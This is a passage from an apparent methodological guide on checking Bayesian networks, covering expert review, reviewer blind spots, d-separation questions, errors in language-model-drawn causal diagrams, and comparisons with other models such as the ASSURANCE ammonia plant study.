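Littlewood and colleagues separate three questions that such feedback might answer: whether the network represents what the expert originally believed, whether it represents what the expert believes after studying its implications, and whether it represents the real world. Their methods address the first two and leave the third out of scope. They also warn that questioning may give experts new beliefs. An expert who adjusts the tables until the output looks right makes the network more consistent with their opinions, but can't then cite that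 output as independent support for the network.

### The spinal network's five reviewers

*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* shows what a separate review group can find. Sixteen clinical experts began building the network, and seven attended the final workshop. The experts settled on 38 variables, made up of 10 risk factors, 17 signs and symptoms, and 11 "judgement factors", most of which are possible conditions. They scored the strength of each possible link from 0 to 3 and included links with a high median score and little spread between scores. This method favours consensus, so it would probably have excluded a link that only a few specialists knew about.

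The developers then recruited five spinal experts who had not helped build the network. After receiving an explanation of Bayesian networks, the experts explored the diagram on their own in an online tool. They commented on whether each variable and link was appropriate and suggested additions, but they did not review the probabilities.

The developers measured agreement between the reviewers and the builders with Gwet's coefficient, which takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. If two people agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 50%, the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The reviewers and builders had a coefficient above 0.8, or "almost perfect" on the usual scale, for nine of the eleven judgement factors.

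For each of six conditions, the table compares the reviewers' agreement with two other checks, the number of factors from published guidance that the network links to the condition and the network's performance on test cases. The performance score is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a case with the condition than to a case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Condition | Published factors linked | Reviewers' agreement | Score on test cases |
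|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) | 5 of 7 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other growth | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 4 of 8 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 2 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 7 of 9 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 1 of 7 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The reviewers identified the problem with fracture, and the published list confirmed it. Compared with the list, the network lacked links from fracture to severe pain and a history of cancer, and it had unsupported links from fracture to bladder and bowel disturbance. Recordings of the builders' discussions showed that they had distinguished fractures caused by injury from those caused by disease, but the network did not include this distinction.

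The reviewers missed the problem with nerve root conditions. They agreed almost perfectly with the builders, although the network contained only one of the seven published factors and performed little better than chance. The builders had concentrated on the most serious diseases, and the factors for nerve root conditions had been dropped during ranking. The reviewers reached no consensus on adding any factor to the network, even for fracture.

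The reviewers were no better at spotting what didn't belong. Agreement was also almost perfect for the nodes representing depression, stress and anxiety, yet the developers later concluded that including these nodes was hard to justify because the network had so few relevant factors.

Infection passed both the review and the comparison with published guidance but scored only 0.60. The developers suggest this is because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and its risk factors are rare. Experts can therefore agree on every factor relevant to an infection even when those factors are not enough to distinguish infected patients from others.

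The test included only 19 basic cases, each with two or three variants, which is too few to be conclusive. Only one basic case was a nerve root condition. Sixteen came from the same published framework that supplied the lists of factors for four of the conditions, so the comparison with the literature and the test of prediction were not fully independent. Even so, the results for infection and nerve root conditions are a reason not to treat agreement as a substitute for accuracy.

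### Agreement, truth and the value of an objection

Infection illustrates the main argument against expert review, which is that it measures agreement and not truth. But review still finds errors, with little effort. Both points are right, because an objection is usually more useful than an approval. A reviewer who objects normally names an arrow, a state or a number that the modeller can check against other evidence, while general approval gives the modeller nothing to check.

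The review of the sugarcane network shows how much one meeting can uncover. Growers burn their cane before harvest to cut transport costs, but they can't burn it when it is wet or the wind is high. Burnt cane also loses quality over time. Price and colleagues invited people with experience of growing cane to review the third version of the network. Five came, and one left early. The day was cold and drizzly, and the participants asked to enter that day's weather and the forecast to see what the network would output.

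The participants agreed with most of the results, including that the cane would still be too wet to burn on the morning of the third day. But they expected it to be dry enough by that afternoon, and said they would burn it then. The network includes only one burning decision a day, in the morning, so it could not represent this choice. The participants also said that nobody would burn a quarter, a half or three quarters of a day's quota, which made three of the decision's states unnecessary. Finally, they corrected how often growers burn, contradicting what the mill's cane procurement manager had told the modellers.

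Running the network probably helped, because growers know what they would do on a wet day better than they know whether a probability table is right. It also brought the review close to a test of prediction. If the modellers had called three days later to ask whether anyone had burned cane that afternoon, they could have compared the network's predictions and the reviewers' judgments with what happened.

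The participants' overall verdicts are less useful. At the end, they wrote down their opinions privately so that nobody could dominate. Two said that the network represented reality "well", one was neutral, and one wrote that it represented 80% of what happens, a figure that was not based on any count. The review was also only partly independent of the network's construction, because the procurement manager had supplied information for the network and chose whom to invite to the review.

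### Five reviewers with one blind spot

A reviewer's silence is evidence only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a fault. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a rough idea of how often reviewers notice faults. It describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine errors. Reviewing a network is a different task, but for an example, 0.3 is a reasonable probability that a reviewer notices a given fault.

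Suppose a network lacks an important factor and each of five reviewers has a 0.3 chance of noticing. If they notice it independently of one another, the probability that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. But suppose they share a blind spot, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same textbook, so that either all of them notice the gap or none does. The probability that all five miss it is then 0.7, the same as for one reviewer.

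A lack of objections is weaker evidence that a network is complete when reviewers have the same blind spot. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that an important factor was missing, each reviewer had a 70% chance of overlooking it, and reviewers never report a gap that isn't there. If five reviewers report nothing, the chance that the factor is missing falls to 0.17 / 1.17, or about 14%, if they are independent, but only to 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%, if they have the same blind spot.

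More reviewers help only if they are independent. Nine independent reviewers would reduce the chance of a miss to 4%, but it would stay at 70% even with ninety reviewers if they all had the same blind spot. If the original five share that blind spot, adding one person from another field who has an independent 0.3 chance of noticing the problem would reduce the chance of a miss to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For the outage network, an engineer who repairs failed services would probably add more than a sixth security analyst.

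Reviewers without shared training can also miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of noticing any given fault in one half of the faults and no chance of noticing those in the other half. The average reviewer still finds 30% of faults, but five independent reviewers would together miss about half, instead of the 17% they would miss if all faults were equally easy to find. This may explain why five specialists missed the nerve root conditions in the spinal network, which checking against a list of published factors revealed within minutes.

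### Anchoring on a finished model

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives, and a reviewer who opens a finished network sees the builders' answer first. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this kind of problem in *Fault trees*, using diagrams that break a system's failure down into its possible causes. People were largely insensitive to what the diagrams left out, and they considered a cause more important when the diagram presented it as two separate branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) starts from the finding that when branches are removed, people do not move all of the lost probability to the branch labelled "all other". These findings suggest that reviewers of the outage network might accept its zero probability of an outage without an attack because the diagram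 shows no other cause.

Coutts (2015), in *Group Assessment of Interview Ready Model Reliability*, acknowledges that a ready-made model may lead, constrain or distract the expert who sees it, but defends using one because senior officials have little time and many people struggle with a blank page. The study's model concerned Australian decisions to send military forces abroad. Coutts built it by marking statements of cause and effect in official texts.

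In a workshop to check that work, specialists in operational research who had not worked on the model first rated how far they agreed with 22 of Coutts's existing interpretations. Of their ratings, 88% were 4 or 5 out of 5. They then read passages with the effect already identified and chose the cause from a list of variables. Their agreement with Coutts on this task, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.44. The two figures use different scales, and choosing an answer is harder than approving one, so anchoring on Coutts's answers can't explain the whole gap. But a modeller who had run only the first exercise would have been far more confident in the interpretations than the second exercise justified.

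The effect may continue once the network is in use. Littlewood and colleagues worry about "tunnel vision", in which assessors become less alert to evidence that the network does not include. Builders often leave out a type of evidence because it is rarely available or rarely matters. People who are used to the network may then overlook that evidence when it is available and matters a great deal.

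The best protection is to ask reviewers for their own answers before showing them the network. Nicholson and colleagues explain that in the BARD system, each analyst must make a first attempt privately before seeing anyone else's. This preserves the group's initial variety of views. Modellers can adapt the rule for outside reviewers, who are usually short of time, by asking for a list instead of a whole network. Reviewers of the outage network could spend ten minutes listing everything that might take the service offline, and then estimate how often an attack would succeed against strong defences. If four of the five list software faults, or put the chance of success nearer 0.1 than 0.02, the modeller has learned something they might never have mentioned if they had seen the finished diagram first.

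## How can a network's structure be checked against domain knowledge?

Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, point out that experts naturally give meaning to the arrows in a diagram, although the missing arrows express the independence assumptions. In the outage network, the arrow from capability to attacks only allows an effect, and the experts could still make that effect tiny when they fill in the table. A missing arrow, such as the one from capability to outages, rules out a direct effect whatever numbers the tables contain. Someone who knows the field can judge whether that claim of independence is believable.

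### Reading independence off a diagram

Two variables are independent if learning the state of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent, given a third variable, if this holds for someone who already knows the third variable's state. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but among children of the same age, foot size does not help predict reading ability.

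In the outage network, the yearly chance of an outage is 4.6% when capability is high and 0.92% when it is low, so capability and outages are dependent. But they are conditionally independent once an analyst knows whether an attack occurred and how strong the defences were, because learning the capability then does not change the chance of an outage.

D-separation is the rule for reading conditional independence claims off a diagram. It considers every path between two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows when finding the paths, and the variables are independent if what the analyst already knows blocks each one. On a chain such as capability → attack → outage, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path that runs through it. For example, a fire can set off an alarm and produce smoke, so an alarm is evidence of smoke, but it is no further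 evidence to someone who already knows about the fire.

By contrast, the path between two causes of a common effect stays closed until the analyst learns about the effect or one of its consequences. Attacks and defences, for example, both influence outages. Before the analyst learns anything about outages, the probability of an attack is 22% whatever the defences. After a year without an outage, it is 18% if the defences were weak but still nearly 22% if they were strong, because an attack on weak defences would more often have caused an outage.

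Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. They are then independent in every distribution compatible with the diagram, by a theorem of Pearl's restated in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). If the diagram implies an independence that is false, the modeller has to change the diagram, because adjusting the probabilities in the tables can't correct it.

### Turning missing arrows into questions

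Wilkerson and Smith turn each claim into a question for experts about whether one fact is relevant to another. One of their examples, simplified from meetings with specialists, is about food insecurity in American neighbourhoods. In the draft network, government benefits and disposable income both affect food insecurity, which in turn affects long-term health. The modeller asks whether knowing a neighbourhood's disposable income would reveal anything about its benefit level. An expert might then remember that income determines who is eligible for benefits, so the network needs an arrow from income to benefits.

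The wording of a question can affect experts' answers even when the logic doesn't change. For a network about school breakfasts, the modeller first asks whether exam results help predict absences once breakfast participation is known. Independence is symmetrical, so asking whether absences help predict exam results tests the same claim. Wilkerson and Smith describe how this second version prompts experts to consider that pupils who miss classes often do worse in exams, and to add an arrow between absences and exam results.

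*Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a chapter of Korb and Nicholson's textbook, describes a program called Matilda that generates questions about a network's structure in plain language. Instead of "d-separation", it uses phrases such as "blocking" and "will not change the belief". Case studies suggested that domain experts could use Matilda to find problems with a network's structure.

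The outage network has three missing arrows, and each gives one question.

| Missing arrow between | Question for the expert | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and defences | Would learning that attackers are highly capable change your estimate of whether defences are strong? | Progress in AI may make existing defences obsolete |
| Defences and attacks | If you knew how capable attackers were, would learning that defences are strong change your estimate of whether a serious attack occurs? | Attackers may choose weaker targets |
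| Capability and outages | If you knew that an attack had occurred and how strong the defences were, would learning the attackers' capability change your estimate of an outage? | Skilled attackers do more damage |

All three objections are reasonable, but accepting them all would put an arrow between every pair of variables, increase the number of probabilities in the tables from 8 to 15, and leave the diagram with no independence claims to check. Most missing arrows are simplifications, so the expert also needs to say whether each omitted effect is large enough to change a decision.

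A larger network has too many pairs of variables without an arrow between them to ask about each one. Alarm, a patient-monitoring network used as a benchmark in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026), has 37 variables and 46 arrows, which leaves 620 such pairs. The modeller could instead ask, for each variable, whether anything else in the network apart from its effects would help predict it once the states of its parents are known. This covers the same claims in 37 questions, but an expert can easily answer "no" without considering each of the other variables. A sensible compromise is to ask this broad question about every variable and the pair-by-pair questions only for pairs that include the outcome.

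### An error that leaves the headline number unchanged

Suppose an expert objects to the third claim, and the modeller adds an arrow from capability to outages. Attacks on weak defences now cause an outage with probability 0.27 if capability is high and 0.05 if it is low. Against strong defences, the probabilities are 0.027 and 0.005.

With high capability, the yearly chance of an outage becomes 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.027), or 6.2%. With low capability, it becomes 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.005), or 0.23%. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives an overall chance of 2.02%, the same as before, but high capability now multiplies the risk by 27 instead of 5.

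Neither testing the headline number nor checking the original tables could reveal this error. Highly capable attackers are behind 68% of attacks, so the average probability of an outage when defences are weak is 0.68 × 0.27 + 0.32 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2, which matches the original figure. An expert who knew exactly how often attacks on weak defences cause outages would therefore approve that figure.

The error matters to anyone who uses the network to predict what happens as AI improves. If the probability of high capability doubled to 0.6, the yearly chance of an outage would rise to 3.8%, but the original network gives 3.1%. If a policy could guarantee low capability, the risk would fall by almost 90%, but the original network gives a drop of a little over half.

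Entering evidence gives only an ambiguous clue to the error. The original network gave a suspiciously low 68% probability that attackers were highly capable after an outage. Adding an arrow from capability to defences raised this to 84%, and adding one from capability to outages raises it to 92%. A reviewer can tell from the low figure that something is missing, but not which arrow. The questions in the table address the two arrows separately.

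### Direction, common causes and feedback

Questions about independence can't always settle which way an arrow points. If the builders reversed the arrow between capability and attacks, they could keep the probability of every combination of events the same by giving attacks a probability of 0.22, and high capability a probability of 0.68 after an attack and 0.19 otherwise. But the reversed network would make capability an effect of attacks, so it would imply that restricting attackers' access to AI does nothing to prevent attacks.

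Modellers who want to predict the results of interventions therefore need other evidence of direction. The order of events often shows the direction, since a cause can't come after its effect. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* also recommends asking directly what causes, prevents or interferes with an event.

An expert who reports a link between two variables may have a common cause in mind. For example, an expert might link attacker capability to weaker defences because capable attackers use AI to find flaws in those defences, or because general progress in AI strengthens attackers and separately makes older security products obsolete. In the second case, the network needs a node for AI progress with arrows to both variables, and keeping AI tools away from attackers would not restore the defences. To distinguish the two cases, the modeller can ask whether the expert would still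 expect the link if general progress in AI stood still.

Some relationships don't fit in a loop-free diagram. In the food insecurity example, an expert mentions that chronic illness and medical bills reduce disposable income, but an arrow from health to income would close a loop. Wilkerson and Smith describe three options: ignore the relationship, split the variables by time so that health in one period affects income in the next, or use a different kind of model with an undirected link.

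Splitting the variables by time can show how much the feedback matters. Suppose half of organisations with weak defences strengthen them after an attack, and attackers' capability in one year is unrelated to their capability in the next. In the second year, the chance of strong defences rises from 60% to 64%, and the chance of an outage falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. For a one-year forecast, the builders could reasonably leave out the feedback and record the omission.

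A network's structure may also be wrong if one of its tables requires a probability that makes no sense. Wilkerson and Smith draft a network of how Americans apply for food assistance, and one table requires the probability that an application succeeds given that the person never applied. They replace the network with an event tree, in which people who don't apply leave the process.

### Mistakes in diagrams drawn by language models

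Studies of AI-drawn diagrams suggest which mistakes are common. Kitson and Constantinou asked three small, inexpensive language models to propose arrows for 26 published networks, with the variables renamed to make memorised answers less likely. The combined proposals included 60% of the published arrows, and 96% of those pointed the right way. Of the proposed arrows that did not match a published one, 31% represented indirect effects, 30% joined variables with a common cause, and only 7% reversed a published arrow.

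*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) likewise found that a language model was better at judging an arrow's direction than whether the arrow existed. It was right about existence only 52% of the time for the Alarm network and 44% for a network about property investment. Some of these errors are debatable, because the benchmark networks came from experts and the literature and may themselves be wrong. For example, Alarm has no causal link between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen), although a kinked tube could plausibly contribute to one by impairing ventilation.

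People also draw different diagrams from the same material. *InsightFlow* (2026) compares AI-drawn and human-drawn causal diagrams of 46 sessions in which patients described their mental health. The AI diagrams scored 0.38 to 0.46 for similarity to the human ones, while the two human annotators' diagrams scored 0.37 to 0.53 for similarity to each other. But the AI diagrams had an average of 1.06 triangles of linked variables, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators. Adding an unnecessary direct arrow beside an indirect route creates a triangle, so the higher average is consistent with the errors that Kitson and Constantinou found.

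Language models may therefore be more useful for suggesting missing arrows than for approving a finished diagram. For each suggestion, the modeller can first ask an expert whether the effect already passes through another variable. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes.

### Keeping the evidence for and against each arrow

Modellers can record their reasons for arrows as well as for factors. In *Clinical Evidence Framework for Bayesian Networks*, Perkins and colleagues built a database to store these reasons and demonstrated it on a network that predicts a dangerous blood-clotting disorder in injured patients. For each arrow, the database can list supporting and conflicting evidence, along with the publication, dataset or expert it came from. The builders explain their omissions in separate entries.

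For example, two publications support an arrow from hypoperfusion, an inadequate supply of oxygen to the tissues, to blood lactate. One of them adds that heavy drinking can also raise lactate. The database records this as an excluded cause, which a clinician treating an intoxicated patient would want to know.

A simple query can list every arrow that lacks supporting evidence, but it can't list every unsupported omission, because a missing arrow has an entry only if someone created one. The builders of the outage network could fix this by creating an entry for each of the three missing arrows and recording why it was left out.

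Sixteen trauma staff filled in a questionnaire after Yet and colleagues demonstrated the system to them. All agreed that they needed a way to review a model's evidence, and 75% said they were unlikely to use a model with an unclear basis even if its published performance was good. This shows demand for evidence records, but the session did not test whether the records help people find mistakes.

### Testing independence with partial data

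An organisation with too few outages to test its forecast may still have data on other parts of the network. For instance, testing whether capability and defences are independent requires no outages. Organisations can also pool their records. A researcher would need roughly 40 attacks of each kind on weak defences to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between outage probabilities of 0.27 and 0.05. By the network's figures, one organisation would take about 1,400 years to experience 40 low-capability attacks on weak defences, but 1,400 similar organisations would together experience that many in about a year.

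With data on every variable, a researcher can test all of a diagram's independence claims and count the failures. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* that this count alone is misleading, because independence tests raise false alarms at an unknown rate and even a correct diagram will fail some of them. They therefore repeatedly shuffle the variables' names among the nodes and count the failures of each shuffled diagram. If more than 5% of the shuffled diagrams do at least as well as the expert's, they consider the expert's diagram falsified. They describe "better than random" as a surprisingly high standard that experts' diagrams often fail to meet.

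Eulig and colleagues' method works poorly on small networks. It uses a 5% limit to decide whether a diagram is distinctive enough to test, based on the share of possible assignments of variables to nodes that produce the same independence claims. The outage network's four variables can be assigned in 24 ways, and only the original assignment produces the same claims, so its share is 4.2%, just under the limit. To pass, the network would have to fail fewer tests than all 23 alternatives. Adding the arrow from capability to outages makes the network more realistic, but it removes an independence claim and makes capability and attacks interchangeable. Two of the 24 assignments, or 8.3%, then produce the same claims, so the method can no longer falsify the network.

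*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tests whether the spread of unusual events from one variable to another is consistent with the diagram, so it might suit incident records. *DMCD* (2026) uses failed independence claims to revise the diagram instead of rejecting it. This is practical, but a modeller who revises a diagram to fit one dataset needs new data to test it again.

### Do these checks concern reliability or validity?

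Pitchforth and Mengersen classify d-separation analysis as a purely structural test. They say modellers often use it to establish internal consistency, which they consider a matter of reliability. They are right when the same experts draw the arrows and answer the questions used to check them. If an expert leaves out the arrow from capability to outages but then says that skilled attackers do more damage, the statement conflicts with the network, and resolving the conflict only brings the network into line with the expert's beliefs.

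Wilkerson and Smith, by contrast, write that modellers can use d-separation to "check the validity of the BN". The argument for this is that a network's independence claims are about the world, so someone other than the builder can find them false. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) gives the example of a diagram in which extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their courseload is fixed. An experiment that found such an effect would falsify the diagram.

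What a d-separation test checks depends on where the answers come from. The builders' own answers test consistency. Answers from separate experts test face and content validity, though those experts may share the builders' blind spots. Suitable data or an experiment can test a claim without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A modeller who reports only that the network "passed d-separation tests" leaves out the most important detail, which is the source of the answers.

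### When experts disagree about the arrows

The first check is whether the experts define the variables the same way. If one takes "serious attack" to mean any attempt and another takes it to mean a successful break-in, they will disagree about whether strong defences make attacks rarer. The right structure also depends on the population the network covers. Wilkerson and Smith's breakfast network has no direct arrow from universal free breakfasts to exam results because it covers only schools in poor areas. A network covering all schools would need that arrow, since offering universal breakfasts would then be a sign of poverty.

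If experts genuinely disagree about an arrow, the modeller can ask them to vote. In *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks*, the modellers drew an arrow when more than 60% of the 600 experts reported a direct influence. Thresholds of 50% and 70% led to similar conclusions about the main dependencies.

But voting on each arrow separately can produce a diagram that nobody proposed. Suppose one expert thinks budgets affect defences, which affect outages. A second thinks defences affect outages, which affect budgets, and a third thinks outages affect budgets, which affect defences. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, and together the arrows form a loop. In the construction study, five senior experts reviewed the draft to guard against this.

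The modeller can also run several structures instead of choosing one. The construction researchers added and removed a few weakly supported arrows and repeated their simulations, and the ranking of the most influential factors stayed stable. This is somewhat reassuring, but the network's design made stability likely. Its tables for delays and cost overruns start from risks that the experts had estimated directly, with and without the technology. Factors such as training could then raise or lower those risks by at most 30% each, so rearranging weak arrows elsewhere could do little to change the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally compare competing structures or model feedback between a technology's perceived success and its later adoption.

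A harder test uses the structures that the experts disagree about. The table combines the outage network's two disputed arrows from capability, using the probabilities already given for each.

| Arrows added | Yearly chance of an outage | If capability is high | If capability is low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.6% | 0.92% | 5 |
| Capability → defences | 2.8% | 7.8% | 0.65% | 12 |
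| Capability → outages | 2.0% | 6.2% | 0.23% | 27 |
| Both | 3.3% | 10.5% | 0.16% | 64 |

An organisation setting its insurance budget might not need to resolve the dispute, since all four networks give a yearly risk between 2.0% and 3.3%. But one that wants to know how much capable attackers add to its risk must take the dispute into account, because the networks' estimates range from 5 times to 64 times. The modeller should report that range and look first for evidence on the arrow from capability to outages, because it changes the ratio most and could be tested with pooled attack records.

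## What does agreement with other models show?

Pitchforth and Mengersen distinguish seven types of validity, three of which depend on comparing the network with other models. For concurrent validity, the network must match part of a related network, preferably one built from data. For convergent validity, it must resemble models of similar systems, and for discriminant validity, it must differ from models of other systems.

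These meanings differ from the ones in psychology, especially for concurrent validity. To test a new depression questionnaire, a psychologist might compare patients' scores with a psychiatrist's diagnosis made in the same week. "Concurrent" refers to the shared timing, and the diagnosis is an independent criterion because it comes from examining the patient. For networks, the comparison is with another model, and timing doesn't matter. That model may be based only on opinion, so the preference for one built from data is important.

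### Comparing a shared fragment

For a concurrent test, the modeller looks for a network that shares a group of nodes with the one under test. The airport network, for example, shares nodes with a model of customer satisfaction at the same airport. The modeller checks that both networks define the nodes the same way and cover similar populations and periods, then compares the arrows and their directions, the states, and finally the probabilities.

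A hypothetical insurer has a network that models attacks on online services. Like the outage network, it has arrows from attacks and defences to outages, but it divides defences into three levels and takes its probabilities from claims records.

| Insurer's level of defences | Attacks | Outages | Share causing an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 150 | 33 | 22% |
| Moderate | 150 | 13 | 9% |
| Strong | 50 | 1 | 2% |

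If "strong" in the outage network covers the insurer's top two levels, the records contain 14 outages in 200 attacks, or 7%, compared with 2% in the network. If the true chance were 2%, the probability of 14 or more outages would be less than 1 in 10,000. Changing the network's figure from 2% to 7% would raise the yearly chance of an outage from 2.0% to 2.7%.

But if "strong" means only the insurer's top level, both figures are 2%. "Weak" then covers the insurer's other two levels, where 15% of attacks caused an outage, somewhat below the network's 20%. So the modeller has to settle what the states mean before comparing the probabilities. The match at 2% is also limited evidence, because if the true chance were 6%, 50 attacks would produce at most one outage about 19% of the time.

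Even a perfect match would support only this fragment. The insurer's records of attacks don't show how often organisations escape attack, so they can't support the 0.22 yearly chance of an attack.

### Similar systems and different ones

For a convergent test, Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend a comparison model whose subject is as close as possible to the network's own. It can be a different type of model of the same system or a Bayesian network of a similar system. The outage network's builders might choose a Bayesian network that models ransomware attacks on hospitals. They would pair up nodes that play the same role, compare the arrows between them, and check whether the two networks divide the paired variables into similar states.

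The exact probabilities needn't match, because hospitals and online services differ, but their pattern should be similar. In the outage network, strong defences make an attack ten times less likely to cause an outage. If strong defences made an attack only three times less likely to shut down a hospital, the builders would need to explain the difference or reconsider their figure.

A discriminant test is most useful when the comparison model is also fairly close in subject. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest starting with models of distant subjects and moving closer, ending with one from a field adjacent to that used for the convergent test. A network of storms and power failures at data centres would be a suitable comparison for the outage network. The season affects whether a storm occurs, and storms and backup power affect whether the service goes down.

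The storm and attack networks have the same arrangement of arrows, which should worry the attack network's builders. Storms strike data centres regardless of how good their generators are, so the storm network needs no arrow from backup power to storms. Attackers choose their targets, however, so the comparison draws attention to the attack network's missing arrow from defences to attacks.

### Picking the real network from altered versions

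Lee Schruben's *Establishing the credibility of simulations* (1980) introduced a test named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Experts see unlabelled output from a simulation and from the real system, and try to tell which is which. If they can't, the modeller gains confidence in the simulation. If they can, the modeller asks how they did it and uses the answer to improve the simulation.

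Pitchforth and Mengersen adapt the test for networks that have no real output to compare with. Experts who did not build the network see several versions of its structure, states or probabilities, only one of which the builders produced, and choose the version they think is correct. They can choose from the whole set or compare the versions two at a time. The network passes if the experts identify the builders' version, whereas a simulation passed the original test if experts could not identify it.

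In an example with the outage network, six experts each choose among four diagrams. One is the builders' diagram. The second has defences affect attacks instead of outages, the third reverses the arrow from capability to attacks, and the fourth has capability affect outages directly instead of attacks. An expert who guesses has a one in four chance of picking the builders' diagram. If all six guess independently, the probability that at least four pick it is about 3.8%. The probability that at least three do is 17%, so four is a reasonable pass mark if the modeller sets it in advance.

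The 3.8% figure assumes that the alternatives are plausible. If every expert can dismiss two of the diagrams as absurd and guesses between the other two, four or more will pick correctly 34% of the time. The figure also assumes that the experts choose independently and without irrelevant clues. In a test of probability tables, for instance, they might all spot the builders' version because it alone contains round numbers. With only six experts, a network that experts recognise can still easily fail the test. If each has a 60% chance of picking the builders' version, four or more will do so only 54% of the time.

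In practice, this test is closer to a face review than to a test of discriminant validity. The "correct" diagram is only the one the builders drew, so experts who pick it show that they share the builders' beliefs. A failure may be more useful. If five experts prefer the diagram in which defences affect attacks, the builders have a good reason to reconsider that arrow.

### When agreement is evidence

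Two models can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a figure in a network has a 50% chance of being about right, and an independent second model would give a similar figure 50% of the time if the first figure is right and 10% of the time, by coincidence, if it is wrong. Agreement then raises the chance that the first figure is right from 50% to 83%. But if the second team interviewed the same experts and would get a similar figure 90% of the time whether or not the first is right, agreement leaves the chance at 50%.

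Shared literature and shared templates have the same effect. In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer proposed a method for assembling large networks from reusable fragments, which Pitchforth and Mengersen present as a way to take advantage of high concurrent validity. Reuse saves work, but a reused fragment matches its source because it was copied.

Two different methods can also give similar results because they share inputs. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) compares two methods for tracking the risk of a leak from a pipe on an offshore oil installation. Each method turns indicators of technical and operational conditions into scores and combines the scores using weights. Over 25 years, both risk curves rose and fell in waves, and most of their peaks coincided.

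However, the indicators for both methods came from one simulated history of the installation, in which the researchers made the operational and organisational factors rise and fall in waves. The match shows that the methods respond similarly to the same inputs. It would be much stronger evidence about risk if each method had used separate measurements from a real installation.

A modeller can check whether two models are independent by tracing each arrow and probability they share back to its source. A probability that agrees with counted outcomes deserves more weight than one that agrees with a second panel's opinion, provided the first panel did not take its figure from those counts.

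Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, because two conflicting figures for the same quantity can't both be right. Differences between the networks' probability tables can even expose errors that cancel out in the final answer. For example, if a second team thought attacks were half as likely but twice as likely to cause an outage, its network would give the same final answer as the outage network despite having different tables.

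### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

The European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) shows how far analysts can disagree about a single system. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents, one site visit and shared answers to their questions, but they used their own methods, such as fault trees and event trees, which trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident.

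Six teams estimated yearly frequencies for the same list of accidents. When the results differed enormously, the organisers fixed some of the inputs, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | First estimates | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
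| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break at a truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Break at a ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, much of the disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the question differently. They assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and only some allowed for the pipe being out of use for part of the year. Across the accidents, the teams also considered different causes of failure, consulted different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database.

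The estimates for the truck's unloading arm show how a model's structure can affect its result. One team divided the accident into four causes, including a truck moving by accident and a faulty connection. It found data for only one cause and guessed values for the other three, and those guesses dominated its result. Without that team, the recalculated estimates would differ by a factor of 40. But its outlying estimate isn't necessarily wrong, since the other teams may have left out real causes.

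The figures from Lauridsen and colleagues show remaining differences of more than a factor of 100 for the truck's unloading arm, the ship's unloading arm and the truck's tank. Their description of the differences as mostly factors of 10 to 100, with the truck's unloading arm as the only exception, is therefore too favourable. For the truck's tank, using common inputs widened the range, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

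The close agreement on the 10-inch pipe also provides little evidence about the pipe itself, because several teams had used the same failure rate of one in ten million per metre per year. Once they used the same length, their answers had to be nearly the same, whether or not that rate was right for this plant. The organisers did learn something about the analyses from the original disagreement.

The six teams agreed more closely on which accidents were more likely. Four ranked a break at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. This suggests that rankings may be more dependable than absolute figures, although shared databases could explain some of the agreement. The seventh team counted the safety barriers that would have to fail, without estimating each one's reliability, and ranked the truck's tank among the most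 likely accidents. This conflict exposed a weakness in its method, since one strong barrier can protect better than two weak ones.

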